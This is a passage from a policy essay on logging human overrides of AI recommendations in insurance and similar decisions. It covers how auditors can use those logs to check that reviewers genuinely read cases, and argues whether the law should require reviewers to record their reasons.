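Knight adds that the insurer must be able to explain a denial afterwards by identifying who decided, what they knew and how the rules led to that result. That would be good practice, but it goes further than the duty to review the case, as she describes it, because a director could consider every claim carefully and record only a signature.

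| Instrument | Allow overrides | Log that one occurred | Record why | Use the record | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not by name, but systems must log events relevant to risk and monitoring | No, unless the provider's instructions require it | Providers must analyse performance data, and deployers must monitor the system | Binding, mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 |
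| ICO's toolkit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through testing and repeat reviews | A regulator's expectations |
| NIST's framework | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, by evaluating users' input | Voluntary |
| Health-record certification rule | Not addressed | Yes, the software must be able to export the action taken | Optional | No | Condition of certification |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Yes, by requiring independent judgment before a denial | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Binding since July 2026 |

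### What an auditor can do with the log

Suppose a health insurer's system recommends denying some claims, and reviewers override 5% of these recommendations on average. An auditor at the insurer wants to know whether the reviewers are reading the files.

She could begin with each reviewer's override rate. Overriding none of 60 recommendations proves little, because a reviewer who overrides 5% in the long run has about a 1 in 22 chance of doing that. In a team of 20 such reviewers, she should expect about one to do so. Overriding none of 200 is much more suspicious, unless the reviewer gets unusually easy cases, because the chance falls to about 1 in 28,000.

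A direct test would answer the question faster. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. The insurer could add ten recommendations to deny claims that any careful reviewer would pay, using invented patients so that nobody loses treatment.

Next, the auditor could compare groups of patients. Suppose reviewers overrode 80 of 1,000 recommended denials for patients who speak English at home, and 40 of 1,000 for patients who don't. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, and from the rates alone, reviewers appear to favour the first group.

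| Recorded reason | English at home | Another language at home |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's letter supplied new facts | 50 | 12 |
| All other reasons | 30 | 28 |
| Total overrides | 80 | 40 |

The reasons suggest a different explanation, because nearly the whole gap comes from letters. The auditor should find out how patients learn that they can send one, since the insurer may be explaining this only in English. Reviewers may also be asking only some patients for a letter, which would be favouritism after all, so she would need to read some of the files. To make the comparison, she needs data on patients' languages, which the insurer could store separately from the log and link to it only for the audit.

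A few overrides with no usable reason are normal. But if 12 of the 15 blank entries in a month came from one supervisor and benefited one clinic, the auditor would want to know whether the supervisor and the clinic are connected. If everybody left the reason blank on the same afternoon, the form was probably broken.

Finally, the auditor can check whether anyone acted on the reasons. Knight argues that when reviewers keep reversing the same type of recommendation, the rule, data source, model or workflow probably needs to change. The auditor could list the ten most common reasons and ask the insurer what it did about each. Deciding against a change is acceptable if the insurer considered it and someone wrote down why. If 50 reviewers reported the same outdated price list and the insurer can't say who read their reports, it wasn't using the log for oversight.

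### Why a name and a timestamp prove little

Many organisations couldn't support an audit like this, because their logs record little more than who approved a decision and when. Knight describes insurance reviewers who concentrate on the complex cases, check the others for irregularities and approve the whole batch. She says that when a patient later challenges a denial, most insurers can prove that somebody looked at it, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation as they were on the day of the decision. She gives no figures, and CureIS has an interest in insurers finding their records inadequate, but Allegheny County's researchers had the same problem with missing snapshots.

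A record of who approved a decision and when is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. If a log shows that one person approved 300 denials in ten minutes, at two seconds each, that person did not read the files. If the same 300 approvals are spread evenly over an eight-hour day, there is one every 96 seconds, and the reviewer could have read the important page of every file or just clicked "approve" between other tasks.

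Documents about oversight can also fail to show that any takes place. The privacy association IAPP reports that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof that people supervise their AI. It lists better evidence, including a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a clear trigger for intervening, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

A recorded reason isn't proof, since people can invent one, but an auditor can check some reasons against other records. For example, if someone writes that they overrode a recommendation because a sensor had been refitted, the auditor can look for the refit in the maintenance log.

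### Should the law require a reason?

The obvious objection to requiring reasons is that writing them takes time. Suppose an insurer's system makes 5,000 recommendations a day, reviewers override 5% of them, and writing a reason takes 20 seconds. Reasons for the 250 overrides would take 83 minutes a day across the whole staff, which a large insurer could easily spare. Reasons for all 5,000 decisions would take nearly 28 hours. A law that required reasons only for overrides would therefore add little work, but it would also give reviewers who are short of time another incentive to accept the recommendation.

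Compulsory recording can also produce reasons that satisfy the law but are uninformative, as most were at the Riyadh hospitals. A legal duty might produce more sensible-looking answers than the hospitals got, but an employer worried about inspections could get the same result by giving staff a list of approved phrases.

Recording reasons also creates privacy risks. A reason for paying a medical claim may reveal a diagnosis, and years of reasons form a detailed record of how each employee thinks. The longer the law requires an organisation to keep these records, the more harm a leak or a vindictive manager could do.

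One argument for legally requiring organisations to record override reasons is that voluntary record-keeping can penalise careful ones. Under the AI Act, a deployer has to act once it has "reason to consider" that a system presents a risk. A utility whose log contains 30 detailed complaints about false readings will find it hard to claim that it had no such reason. Another utility with the same fault but no recorded reasons can more easily plead ignorance. Requiring both to record reasons would remove that advantage.

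A shared duty would also help providers find faults that no single customer could see. If 20 utilities buy the same pump system and each has three overrides a year because of refitted sensors, none of them is likely to notice a pattern. The provider would see 60 overrides with the same cause, but only if all the utilities recorded reasons in a similar form and passed them on. Article 72 already requires the provider to analyse performance data, but deployers have no duty to supply it.

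On balance, the law should require reviewers to give reasons for decisions that could seriously harm somebody, such as denying treatment or refusing a job, whether they accept the AI's recommendation or override it. That would protect the people with most to lose without making it easier to agree with the system than to disagree. For routine decisions, recording reasons for only a random sample would cost less and expose less private information. Regulators should ask organisations what they changed because of the reasons they collected, since reasons given in approved phrases will not help anyone answer that question.
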